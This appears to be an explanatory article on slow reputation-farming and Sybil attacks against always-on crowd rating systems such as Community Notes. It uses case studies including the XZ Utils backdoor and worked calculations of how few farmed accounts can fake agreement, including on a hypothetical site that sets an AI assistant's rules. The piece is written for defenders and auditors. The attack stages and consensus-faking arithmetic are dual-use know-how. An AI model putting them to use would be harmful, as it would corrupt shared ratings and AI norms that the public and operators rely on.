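# Slow manipulation of always-on crowd rating systems by accounts that farm reputation

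## How always-on rating systems work and what makes an attack slow

An always-on rating system has no closing date and updates its results as ratings arrive. The best-known one is Community Notes, in which users of the social network X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate those notes as helpful or not. It began in January 2021, when X was still Twitter, as a small pilot called Birdwatch. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) set out the scoring method that remains its core. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford University and members of X's Community Notes team, reports that Meta, TikTok and Google now run systems built on the same idea. It identifies X and Meta as the only two companies known to have made their algorithms public.

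Ratings that many people see and trust are worth manipulating. The crude method is to have many accounts rate one target in an afternoon, a pattern most operators recognize. Slow manipulation is harder to notice. Always-on rating systems use past ratings to decide how much weight to give each rater, so an attacker can run accounts that rate sensibly for months to build up their reputation, then use them together to manipulate the ratings of a few chosen items.

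In an invented example, a company that makes an AI assistant runs a public site where people rate proposed rules for it. Anyone with a verified phone number can join. Members propose rules and can rate any of one another's proposals at any time as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. When a rule scores high enough, the company adds it to the assistant's guidelines. The ratings shape the assistant's AI norms (the written rules, preference data or reward signals that determine how an AI system should behave). One proposal reads "When a user asks about a contested law, give the best case on each side." Another reads "When discussing the health risks of a product, do not name its manufacturer." Some people may honestly support the manufacturer rule, for instance because they think it is fair to firms whose products are still under study, but some manufacturer would presumably support it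 out of self-interest.

An item is whatever people rate, which on this site is a proposed rule. The raters are accounts, which may not correspond one-to-one with people. Rater reputation is any standing that an account gets from its past ratings: the right to take part, more weight, or a recorded viewpoint.

In its pilot, Twitter came close to simply counting votes, requiring 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Outside researchers soon pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse this rule. Jay Baxter, who led the early work on the algorithm, explains why the team dropped it in *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with Baxter, Coleman and colleagues. When the data and the code are both public, he says, "you can't just naively add up the votes". The team settled on bridging, which scores items by the support they get from people who usually disagree. The algorithm finds these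 people from their earlier ratings, not from questions about their politics, and checks whether they now agree on the note. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes* page, Meta's version also uses only each contributor's rating history.

Suppose members of the rules site mainly disagree about whether the assistant should be tightly restricted or left alone. Under bridging, a rule that 900 members on the restrictive side love and nobody else has rated can score below a rule that 30 members from each side like.

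### The scoring model

Community Notes finds this sort of agreement by trying to predict every rating. With "helpful" coded as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, the prediction for rater u and note n is:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The first term, μ, is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful. The second, i_u, is this rater's leniency, or how readily they approve of notes. The product f_u · f_n accounts for viewpoint. The rater position, f_u, is an account's place on the main line of disagreement, which the algorithm infers from the account's past ratings, and f_n is the note's place on the same line. The product raises the predicted rating when f_u and f_n have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The remaining term, i_n, is the note intercept or agreement score, which is the part of a note's support that rater positions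 and leniency do not explain.

In production, each rater's or note's position is a single number, which on X roughly tracks left and right, although nobody programmed it to. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the sign is arbitrary, because flipping it for every rater and every note at once leaves the predictions unchanged. A positive sign alone therefore doesn't show which side a rater or note is on.

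The software fits values for all raters and notes together, minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings plus a penalty for large values. According to *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, X refits the model every hour and penalises the intercepts much more heavily than the positions. The model therefore explains as much of a note's support as possible by viewpoint, and only the remainder goes into i_n.

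If the raters' numbers are held fixed, scoring one item amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with rater position on the horizontal axis and rating on the vertical axis. The slope is f_n, and the agreement score i_n is the line's height at position zero minus the baseline μ + i_u. In an invented example for the rules site, restrictors sit at +0.5, their opponents sit at −0.5, and everyone's baseline is 0.35. If all the restrictors rate a rule 1 and all their opponents rate it 0, the line rises from 0 to 1 and its height at position zero is 0.5, so the agreement score is 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. If both camps rate the rule 1, the line is flat at 1 and the score is 0.65.

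Now take a rule that only restrictors have rated, every one of them with a 1. Any number of lines pass through that single cluster of points, and the penalties decide among them. If the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, the cheapest line gives a score of about 0.29, and more restrictors will not lift it further. (All these figures leave out the shrinkage that the penalties also cause, which is largest for items with few ratings.)

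X displays a note when i_n passes a fixed threshold, typically 0.40. In the example, only the rule that both camps liked passes. In the public data of January 2025, which hold 126.9 million ratings on 1.85 million notes, only 7.9% of notes had the status "helpful" and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. X uses the formula to measure agreement and adds further checks, some of them aimed at manipulation.

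It also makes the system vulnerable. The rule that only restrictors have rated is stuck at 0.29. A few 1s from accounts with −0.5 on record would flatten the line and move the score towards 0.65. Because the calculation uses only ratings, the result would be the same whether those accounts belonged to real opponents of restriction or to someone who spent the spring rating as an opponent would. When accounts under common control produce apparent agreement between opposed groups, Selvam and colleagues call it synthetic consensus.

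### What an attacker can farm

Reputation farming is rating in an approved way to gain standing to misuse later, and a farmed account is one that gained its reputation this way. "Standing" covers an account's permission to rate, the weight given to its ratings, and its recorded viewpoint. The distinction matters because an account can have one of these without the others, and a defence that protects one may not protect the others.

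Permission is the simplest of these. When Twitter revised the entry rules for Birdwatch, it required new contributors to have a verified phone number from a trusted US carrier, at least six months on the platform and no recent rule violations. Contributors who met these requirements could rate notes, but they could write them only after reaching a "Rating Impact" of five. They started at zero and raised their score by reliably identifying which notes were helpful and which were not. An account either has such a permission or lacks it, and an attacker can get it by doing what a conscientious newcomer does. Predicting the group's verdict may even be easier for someone with no stake in the subject.

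A rating system can give some raters more weight than others, but the core model weights them all equally. Goyal and colleagues show this by writing the agreement score as a kind of average. They subtract from each rating the part that μ, leniency and viewpoint explain, add up what is left, and divide by the number of ratings plus a constant, so every rater's remainder counts once. X departs from this equality by fitting the model twice. It drops raters from the second round if their first-round record matches the outcomes too rarely (the LessWrong explainer puts the threshold at about two thirds), which gives them a weight of zero and everyone else a weight of one.

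Goyal and colleagues propose replacing i_n in the formula with ρ_u · i_n, where ρ_u measures how closely a rater's past ratings track agreed quality after accounting for viewpoint. A rater's influence on new scores then grows with ρ_u. This is meant to reduce the influence of careless and hostile raters, and it should work on accounts that are careless or hostile from the start. But an account that rates honestly for a year would earn a high ρ_u like any other good rater, and would still have it when the attack begins.

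An account's recorded viewpoint is the asset that operators are least likely to recognise as one. It only describes how the account has rated, so nobody grants it as a privilege or revokes it for bad behaviour. But it is valuable under bridging, because an item needs support from the opposing side to pass. An account can acquire a viewpoint just by rating consistently, even if its ratings are neither wise nor fair. Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten well-placed ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the threshold in the core model.

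A new account starts at zero, and the penalty on large values keeps it near there until it has rated enough to show a leaning. The model therefore treats new raters as neutral. Goyal and colleagues regard this as both a strength and a vulnerability, because it keeps noisy guesses about new raters out of the results but also makes them look like impartial judges, whose opinions affect the score most. Fresh accounts would therefore already be of some use to an attacker on the rules site, and farming reputation would also allow the attacker to impersonate opponents.

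These assets can conflict. An account that rates as a fierce partisan builds a clear position, but it will often rate against the outcome on notes that both camps agreed about. On X, that could push its match rate below the threshold, and its ratings would then lose all their weight. An attacker who wants both a clear position and a high enough match rate has to choose more carefully what to rate, which takes more time. How strong this conflict is in practice probably depends on how many items the two camps actually disagree about.

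### The stages of a slow attack

To attack the rules site, a firm that wants the manufacturer rule adopted first needs accounts that look like different people. Douceur named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He distinguishes an entity, the actual party, from an identity, the name under which it appears, and defines a Sybil attack as "the forging of multiple identities". Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one person or organisation controls and that pass as different people.

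One of Douceur's results about computer networks closely fits an always-on site. Suppose a system admits each identity that proves it has some resource, such as computing power. If the system tests identities one after another, a single attacker can get any number of them in by reusing the same resource for each test. Preventing this requires testing all identities at the same time, which a site that takes new members every day cannot do. Douceur's solution is a trusted central authority that certifies that each identity belongs to a different entity. A phone check relies on phone carriers for this, although a carrier confirms only a number and one person can hold several. Douceur also warns about relying on such implicit authorities, because an unrelated change on their side can undo the protection. If phone numbers become cheaper, for example, the rules site's phone check gets weaker even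 if the site changes nothing.

The next stage is farming, in which the firm's accounts spend some months rating proposals that have nothing to do with manufacturers. Some accounts rate as restrictors do and others as their opponents do. This stage takes the most work and is the hardest to object to, because a sincere member could have cast any one of these ratings. Many of them will even have improved the site's results.

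Then the accounts wait. A sleeper account behaves normally for a long time before anyone uses it in an attack. A rule like Twitter's six-month requirement forces attackers to wait or to buy accounts from someone who has. Attackers also have reasons to wait by choice. A long gap between the farming and the misuse puts the revealing part of an account's history outside the few weeks that an investigator is likely to look at first. Waiting also lets the firm choose when to attack, such as a week when the manufacturer rule has drawn few honest ratings and each additional one moves the score further.

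Misusing the accounts can take just an hour. Those with a restrictive record and those with a permissive record all rate the manufacturer rule helpful, the line flattens, and the score passes 0.40. This need not cause a noticeable surge in ratings, and the rest of the site continues as before. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters who coordinated against one group of notes and left all the other notes untouched. The attack is slow because of the long interval between an account's first rating and its first misuse.

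In the last stage, the firm reuses or replaces the accounts. If they survive, it can use them on another rule, so that the time and fees spent building them serve both attacks. But each joint appearance adds to the accounts' shared history, and Selvam and colleagues note that the pattern becomes more visible as the same group appears on more targets. The firm can instead abandon the accounts and build new ones. Operators of online games encountered this problem long ago. The game designer Raph Koster (Koster, in *Rep systems*) observed that people with bad reputations just start a new identity, and that where players seldom meet twice the incentive to behave well can reverse, so that they "farm good rep in order to blow it on a big bad action". Rating sites are much the same, since most raters never meet and the owner of a ruined account loses only the time and fees spent building it.

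### What a closing date changes

Brigading is a sudden, visible rush of coordinated votes or comments on one target. The largest case on record hit a scheduled consultation in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. Those rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. A 2021 report by the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, according to Arbel's summary for the Associated Press, *New York Attorney General* (2021).

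Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC, or about 50 cents apiece. It hired six marketing firms to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. The firms instead made up the comments and signed them with the names of real consumers who had not agreed, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Investigators did not find that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. There were also fake comments in favour of net neutrality. A 19-year-old student in California used automated software to send 7.7 million of them under false names, and another 1.6 million came from a source that investigators never identified.

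None of these fake commenters had a track record. A comment required a name and an address, and a new name counted as much as any other, so there was no reputation to build and no reason to wait. The comments' influence came from their volume. According to internal documents obtained by the Attorney General's office, the industry campaign meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

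A closing date is a great help to a defender because the list of submissions stops changing. An auditor can remove duplicates, write to a sample of the people named, and return to the same list a year later. The investigation of the FCC comments went roughly this way. Pullen (2017) reported in *Fortune* that by November 2017 the Attorney General had been investigating for six months, more than half of the comments looked fake, and his office had put up a website where people could search for their own names. By 2021 a firmer estimate put the fake share at about four in five. A deadline also allows an agency to delay its decision until someone has checked the list, but does not require it to. The FCC repealed the rules in 2017, more than three years before the full account of the comments arrived.

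A deadline also helps attackers because they know when to act. They can concentrate all their effort in one window, their identities don't need to keep any value afterward, and honest users who arrive after the window closes can't outvote them.

Without a deadline, most of this reverses. Honest raters can undo a result. On X, a note that gains "helpful" status becomes more prominent, attracts more ratings, and may lose the status again. But the attacker can choose when to act, make a small move, watch what happens and adjust. X makes the watching easier by publishing all ratings after 48 hours, which it does so that outsiders can check the system. Auditing is harder than with a deadline because scores shift each time the model is refit, the evidence against a group of accounts is scattered over months of unremarkable ratings, and no particular date gives anyone a reason to look.

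Brigading also happens on always-on systems. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers that asked its followers to rate one note unhelpful, and the note lost its status within about a day. That request was public, and the ratings came soon after it. A slow attack has no public request, and the preparation may happen half a year before it has any effect.

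Closing each item separately gives an operator only some of the benefits of a deadline. X partly does this by locking the status of notes once they are two weeks old. A similar lock on the rules site would usefully give the company a fixed list of ratings for every adopted rule, but it would leave the accounts open. An account's ratings on locked items still determine its permissions, weight and position on every open item, so a farmed account keeps the benefit of its whole history in each new vote.

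## What slow campaigns on record did and how long they took

The best-documented campaigns each show part of a slow attack. The campaigns against rating systems were small or are supported by little evidence. The only one with a full record of patient preparation took place in software development, where a volunteer manually gave the attacker trusted status.

### Community Notes in the 2024 UK election

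The case closest to the attack on the rules site comes from Community Notes. The news publication Indicator examined notes on posts by Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party during the 2024 UK election. It found five accounts that worked together to keep corrective notes off those posts. They regularly wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which contributors use to argue that a post is not misleading, sometimes with identical text. They also rated 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts unhelpful. Across 84 posts, visible notes lost their status more often than usual. Indicator thinks this may be the first documented case of systematic manipulation of Community Notes for political purposes.

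Two of the five accounts were active almost exclusively during the election, so any preparation was probably brief. The other three may have had longer histories, but so would any sincere party supporter who had been rating notes for a while. All five could write notes. If the Birdwatch entry rules still applied, each must first have built a little standing through its ratings, though nobody has shown that they did so with the election in mind.

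The group had an easier task than the firm in the rules-site example, because it only had to weaken existing support, while the firm has to create support on a side that does not want its rule. A visible note whose score is just above the threshold disappears if that score drops slightly. Indicator links its finding to simulations in which a small minority of bad raters suppressed the notes they targeted.

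The evidence of coordination is fairly good, since independent people rarely write identical sentences. It is harder to say how much the five accounts achieved, because notes on a party leader's posts during an election also attract ratings from many sincere supporters, and some of those notes would have lost their status anyway. Indicator reports that the group failed to remove some notes and that its arguments were not always wrong. It is not known who ran the accounts. One person with five accounts could leave the same public ratings as five party members in a chat group, and neither X nor the press offices of the Conservative and Labour parties answered Indicator's requests for comment.

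On 20 February 2025, X's owner, Elon Musk, made a much larger accusation, posting that Community Notes "is increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and that he was working on a fix. He was responding to a post that disputed a 57% approval rating for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. His only argument in the post, as quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk wants to 'fix' Community Notes on X*, was that a poll under Zelensky's control could not be credible, and he identified no accounts or pattern of ratings.

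Contributors who trusted the poll could have rated the notes sincerely, so a disagreement about the poll is not evidence of manipulation. Musk was better placed than almost anyone to support the claim, because X has login and device records that outsiders can't see. Governments may well have tried what he described, but his post adds very little evidence that they did.

### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

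XZ Utils is free software for compressing files. Many Linux systems include its library, and on some of them the remote login program loads it. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of it.

Jia Tan sent a harmless patch, or proposed change to the code, in October 2021 and another a month later. More followed, which seem fine even in retrospect. In April 2022 other accounts began pressuring Collin. One, called Jigar Kumar, complained that a patch of Jia Tan's had not gone in, although Collin had already accepted four others. In June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues limited what he could do on an unpaid project and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Two weeks later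 another account, called Dennis Ens, suggested that he hand the project over. The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data. The accounts were probably Sybils that the attacker created to get Jia Tan promoted.

By 30 December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the code directly. They published their first release of the package in March 2023, eleven months before the attack. During those eleven months, a newcomer under the name Hans Jansen contributed a feature that the backdoor would later rely on, and Jia Tan switched off that feature in an automated testing service. Both changes had a plausible technical reason.

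On 23 February 2024, after nearly 28 months of useful work, Jia Tan added a backdoor hidden in files that looked like test data. It would have let the attacker run commands on an affected machine without logging in. The public learned of it five weeks later, on 29 March. By then the tampered versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux.

A developer found the backdoor after noticing over several weeks that remote logins used a lot of processing time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He measured login attempts at about 0.8 seconds with the tampered library and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected that someone had tampered with the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux, and then traced the problem to XZ Utils itself. Jia Tan's long record of contributions played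 no part in his investigation.

Manipulating a rating site produces no technical symptom like the slow login. The server does the same work for a dishonest "helpful" rating as for an honest one, and nothing crashes when the wrong rule passes 0.40. An investigator has only the accounts and their ratings to examine.

Waiting also carried a risk for the attacker. In late February 2024 a developer proposed a change to another Linux component that would apparently have defeated the attack, an idea discussed publicly a month earlier. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that this may have hurried the attacker. If he is right, reputation can lose its value before an attacker uses it. The same could happen on the rules site if the company changed how it scores proposals.

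Jia Tan needed only one well-placed account, because a single overworked maintainer could grant full access, but earning that access took fourteen months of competent programming. An attacker on a bridging site needs several accounts, since each has a small share of the influence. Keeping each one in good standing might take a few clicks a week.

The published clues to who was behind the name Jia Tan are weak. Some of Jia Tan's changes carried a different time zone from the rest, and a participant on a security mailing list suspected that these were made during visits to an intelligence agency. In reply, joeyh (2024) pointed out in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* that Collin had processed many of them, which could have given them his time zone. An auditor who tries to infer a rater's location from an account's active hours faces a similar difficulty, because the timestamps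 may reflect the software or a schedule the attacker chose.

### Elected administrators on Chinese Wikipedia

Wikipedia's users elect administrators, who have more power to edit articles than ordinary users. On 13 September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the site, permanently banned seven users from mainland China and removed the administrator rights of twelve others. It also warned twelve users about canvassing during elections, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). The Foundation had been investigating members of Wikimedians of Mainland China, a group that began in 2017 and claimed more than 280 members, as The Record's *Wikimedia bans seven Chinese users citing "security risk"* reports.

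The conflict was visible for some time before the bans. Global Voices' *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (2021) describes mainland and Hong Kong users fighting over the articles on Hong Kong's 2019 protests. Two months before the bans, Hong Kong Free Press reported alleged threats against Hong Kong users, including a suggestion in a chat group that members report them to the city's national security police.

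Maggie Dennis, a vice president of the Foundation, said it had found "infiltration of Wikimedia systems", including elected bodies and positions with access to personal information. She said some people had ingratiated themselves with the community to gain access and advance an agenda. She also said outside groups could exploit or harm other users because the community already trusted those users.

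An attacker who takes over trusted users in this way can skip the farming. On the rules site, a manufacturer could pay or threaten a member who had rated sincerely for three years. The account's history would look normal until its first dishonest rating, so checking how it earned its reputation would not help.

The group was four years old at the time of the bans, but members had ordinary reasons to join, such as helping new users learn to edit, so its age does not mean that anyone had spent four years preparing an infiltration. The disputed standing, that of an administrator, was also much harder to get than a rater's, since candidates had to win votes. On wikis that unlock protected pages automatically after a set number of edits, an account can gain access more easily by padding its count with trivial corrections.

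Outsiders cannot judge the Foundation's case well. The group called the accusations unsupported and said its members had no chance to reply before the bans. The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer-produced newspaper, published the account of an administrator who had lost their rights. In it, the Foundation told a colleague who asked for details that it did not want to explain its reasons at that point and would not accept an appeal. The Foundation may have had good reason for secrecy, since Dennis said some users had been physically harmed as a result of the infiltration. She spoke of "external groups" and, in the statements that Hong Kong Free Press quotes, did not accuse a government of running the operation.

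### Chinese-linked networks in 2026

State-linked operators try to build accounts that last. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. One, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and produced comments and cartoons blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The other, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American tariffs and technology policy.

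The Data Center Bandwagon operators asked ChatGPT to edit their internal work reports, so OpenAI could see what they were trying to do. They wanted "persistent and credible accounts" that would stay usable long term, and they tried to anticipate platforms' enforcement. A report about Facebook recommended realistic everyday personas and backup accounts. This is close to reputation farming, although the operators wanted to reach readers, not build a rating history.

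OpenAI judged that these operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. It could not establish which institution the users behind Tech and Tariffs belonged to. They wrote in terms typical of people in China's public security system, and one described running a "water army", a common Chinese name for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Someone who runs a rating system may therefore learn that a group of accounts is "Chinese" without knowing who paid for the work or whether any official directed it.

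On 27 August X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Only 200 of them had posted about AI data centres in a way that X thought could manipulate the debate. Some of the cartoons that X showed had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. The two announcements therefore partly describe the same activity and should not be counted as separate campaigns.

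The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the posts in a database of material from suspended X accounts. An unusual hashtag in X's screenshots led him to 90 posts, all from January, and he identified at least 59 accounts whose posts had drawn no engagement. He thought X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gather a following. X had not published reach figures or details of the link to China, nor had it explained what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

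The part of the network that Linvill could examine was active for only a few days. OpenAI found that neither of the two campaigns it examined had gained much authentic engagement. It put Tech and Tariffs in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which grades how far an influence operation spreads, because the activity stayed on one platform and did not reach beyond its own network.

Older accounts do not necessarily find an audience. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) describes a network in which many accounts had been active since 2022. One of their posts got more than 44,000 views, but most got far fewer, and most of the reposts came from bots. The Russian Internet Research Agency, known for posing as American activists around the 2016 election, also ran Twitter accounts that looked like local newspapers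 and shared real local news. As far as is publicly known, it lost these accounts before using them to spread anything false.

Low engagement is much less reassuring on a rating site than on a social network, where a post that nobody reads cannot persuade anyone, because a rating affects the score even if no one looks at the account behind it. Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten well-placed ratings can be enough, so the number of accounts that Linvill traced would be large for an attack on a few items. However, X seems to have removed those accounts long before they could have met a six-month entry rule or built up a rating history.

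The companies that published these findings also have an interest in the subject, because OpenAI depends on data centres, as do Musk's AI businesses. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest". Linvill's check independently supports the claims that the posts existed and failed to attract readers. It is much weaker evidence of who ran them, because the details about a contractor and its government clients come from OpenAI's own records.

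Most opposition to data centres in the US was sincere. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from a survey in February and March. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, halted construction there that month and said he had acted on what his constituents told him, not on anything from China. OpenAI also said the operators were exploiting concerns people already had.

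If the company behind the rules site finds that 60 farmed accounts and 2,000 real members supported the manufacturer rule, it should remove the farmed accounts' ratings and score the rule again. It could easily make the mistake of treating all support for the rule as a sign of manipulation, which would silence the real members too.

### Why the record is hard to read

The cases differ a good deal in how much anyone knows about them:

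| Case | Accounts | Preparation | Misuse | What exposed it | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes, 2024 UK election | 5 | Unknown, probably brief for two | During the election | Matching texts and ratings | Unknown |
| XZ Utils | 1, plus at least 3 probable helpers | Nearly 28 months | 5 weeks | Slow logins and software errors | Unknown |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 19 banned or stripped of rights, 12 warned | Unknown | Alleged canvassing and abuse of access | Press reports and an internal investigation | Disputed |
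| Data-centre posts on X | 200 by X's count, at least 59 traced | Little sign of any | A few days in January 2026 | Company records | Probably a contractor for Chinese provincial governments |

Only XZ Utils has a well-documented start and end, so we can't tell from these cases how long a slow campaign usually takes. There is also no evidence in any of them that a state farmed rater reputation in a bridging system. The UK case involved such a system, but it is not known who ran the campaign, and there is no evidence of a long period of farming. The Chinese networks probably had government clients, but they are only known to have posted, not rated.

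The table lists only campaigns that someone caught, usually because of an avoidable mistake. The accounts in the UK reused sentences, the XZ backdoor slowed logins, and the Data Center Bandwagon operators gave their internal reports to an American company's chatbot. More careful attackers might not appear, so the table probably makes slow campaigns look clumsier than they are.

A successful attack on a bridging system would be especially hard to notice. On the rules site, members would see a proposal pass with support from both camps, which is the result the site is designed to find. Some might dislike the result, but they would have no particular reason to suspect the ratings. The fake comments to the FCC used the names of real people, who could search for themselves and object. Farmed accounts can use invented identities, so there may be nobody to find their name misused and complain.

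The absence of known attacks is therefore only as informative as the checks that would have found them. Suppose the company starts with a 30% estimate that someone attacked its site in the past year. If its checks would expose nine attacks out of ten, a year without a discovery should lower that estimate to about 4%:

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10) ≈ 0.04

If its checks would expose only one attack in ten, the same quiet year lowers the estimate to just 28%. (Both figures assume that the checks raise no false alarms.)

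Finding no attacks lowers the estimated chance of a hidden attack in both calculations. Perhaps few people have tried to farm rater reputation because buying advertisements or flooding a platform with posts seems simpler. But a company that has never measured how often its checks catch a planted attack does not know which calculation applies to it, and it cannot find out by waiting through another year without detections.

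## How few farmed accounts can fake agreement between opposed groups

A company that has never caught an attack on its site can still calculate how easy one would be by working out how many extra ratings would push each item's score over the threshold. Some items need fewer than ten farmed accounts, while others need so many that an attacker would probably try another method.

### Why a viewpoint can be made to order

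Community Notes infers a rater's position only from their ratings, so an attacker who knows roughly how one camp rates can build an account that the model places in that camp.

Selvam and colleagues tested this on a copy of the public data. They gave 100 simulated accounts 100 ratings each and tried to spread the accounts' positions evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, which covers most of the range that real raters occupy. After they refitted the model, the positions ran from −0.4 to +0.4. This did not depend on a bug in X's software, because the model worked as designed on ratings that did not come from 100 different people.

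Inferring a rater's position from their ratings works reasonably well for honest contributors. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), an analysis of about 1.07 million Community Notes raters, matched nearly two million notes to their writers' rating records and found that 71.2% of the notes fell in the writer's own camp, compared with 50% expected by chance. A rater's position therefore usually reflects something real about the person. An operator could use the same comparison to check accounts that both write and rate, but almost three notes in ten fall outside the writer's camp, so a mismatch is weak evidence against any one account. Accounts that only rate can't be checked this way.

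### A score worked by hand

Suppose someone on the rules site proposes the rule "When a user asks how much of a supplement to take, answer without a health warning." Members who want the assistant unrestricted have a rater position of −0.5, and five of them rate the proposal helpful. Members who want the assistant tightly restricted have a position of +0.5, and five of them rate the proposal not helpful. A company that sells supplements wants the proposal to pass.

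In the Community Notes data, the general tendency to rate notes helpful (μ) and the average rater's leniency are both about 0.17. Subtracting the two from each rating leaves an adjusted value of 0.66 for "helpful" and −0.34 for "not helpful". Without the model's penalties on large values, the best line passes through the average of each camp. The camps are equally far from zero, so the line's height at zero, which is the agreement score, is halfway between the two averages:

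(0.66 + (−0.34)) / 2 = 0.16

The company now adds five "helpful" ratings from farmed accounts. The effect depends entirely on which camp the accounts appear to belong to:

| Ratings added | Average at −0.5 | Average at +0.5 | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| Five helpful at −0.5 | 0.66 | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| Five helpful at +0.5 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Extra support from the camp that already likes the proposal changes nothing. Five accounts that look like restrictors raise the score past the threshold of 0.40. This is synthetic consensus, because the published result would show half the restrictors supporting the proposal when no real restrictor does.

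In this simplified case, the agreement score is the average of the two camps' shares of "helpful" ratings, minus 0.34, so a proposal passes when the two shares add up to more than 1.48. If everyone in one camp likes it, the attacker needs more than 48% of the other camp's ratings to be "helpful".

The number of accounts needed depends on how many real members of the other camp have rated the proposal and what they think of it. With 50 restrictors who all dislike it, the company needs 47 farmed accounts. If 20 of those 50 sincerely like it, the score starts at 0.36 and eight accounts are enough. Faking agreement is much harder when both camps dislike the proposal. With 20 raters in each camp and only a quarter of each in favour, the company would need 76 accounts, almost twice the number of real raters.

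The exact counts will differ in the real model, because the penalties pull scores towards zero and raters are spread along the line instead of sitting at two points. But the hand calculation shows that a few farmed accounts can move an item if it already has solid support on one side and either few real ratings or nearly enough support on the other.

### The manipulation resistance score

Selvam and colleagues turned this into a measure that an operator can calculate for every item. The manipulation resistance score is the smallest number of extra ratings that would lift a note over the threshold. Finding the exact minimum would mean trying every combination of ratings, so they estimate it. They add the single rating that would raise the note's score most, recalculate the score, and repeat until the note passes. The estimate is the number of ratings added.

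They applied it to the public data of late January 2025, using only notes whose status X had not yet locked. The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten extra ratings would raise above 0.40. In the middle column, the added accounts can take only the positions that the simulated accounts reached, while in the last column they can take positions across the wider range found among real raters.

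| Agreement score before the attack | Movable with positions from −0.4 to +0.4 | Movable with positions from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes short of the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline figure of 10.7% is for notes below the median score and assumes the attacker can reach any position a real rater holds. With the positions the simulation actually reached, the figure is 7.0%. Each row includes the rows above it, so most of the movable notes have scores between 0.24 and 0.40. These notes already had fair support and might have passed with a few more honest ratings. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be made to pass with so few ratings, which fits the hand calculation.

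This is partly reassuring for the company that runs the rules site. A handful of farmed accounts will not get it to adopt a rule that both camps find absurd, but they could get it to adopt a rule that one camp likes and the other hasn't paid much attention to. A firm with a commercial interest can write its proposal to fit that description.

The percentages will not carry over, and another site's operator would have to run the calculation on its own data. Notes with more ratings were generally harder to move, so a site whose proposals get 30 ratings each may be more exposed than X. X sets the strength of the penalties by the average number of ratings per note across the whole system. If an operator follows X's method but scales the penalties to each item's own count, items with few ratings will look easier to move than they are, and items with many ratings will look harder.

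The attack also works when accounts are placed somewhat imprecisely. When Selvam and colleagues let each added account miss its intended position by up to 0.15, the attack needed at most one extra rating in 99% of cases.

An auditor can test how narrowly a rule passed by removing its most influential "helpful" ratings until it fails. In the supplement example, removing one of the five farmed ratings lowers the score from 0.41 to 0.38, enough to make the rule fail. The auditor can see that adoption depended on a single rating without knowing which accounts are fake. A narrow margin is not evidence of an attack, since many honest proposals also pass narrowly, but the auditor can use this test to decide which ratings to check.

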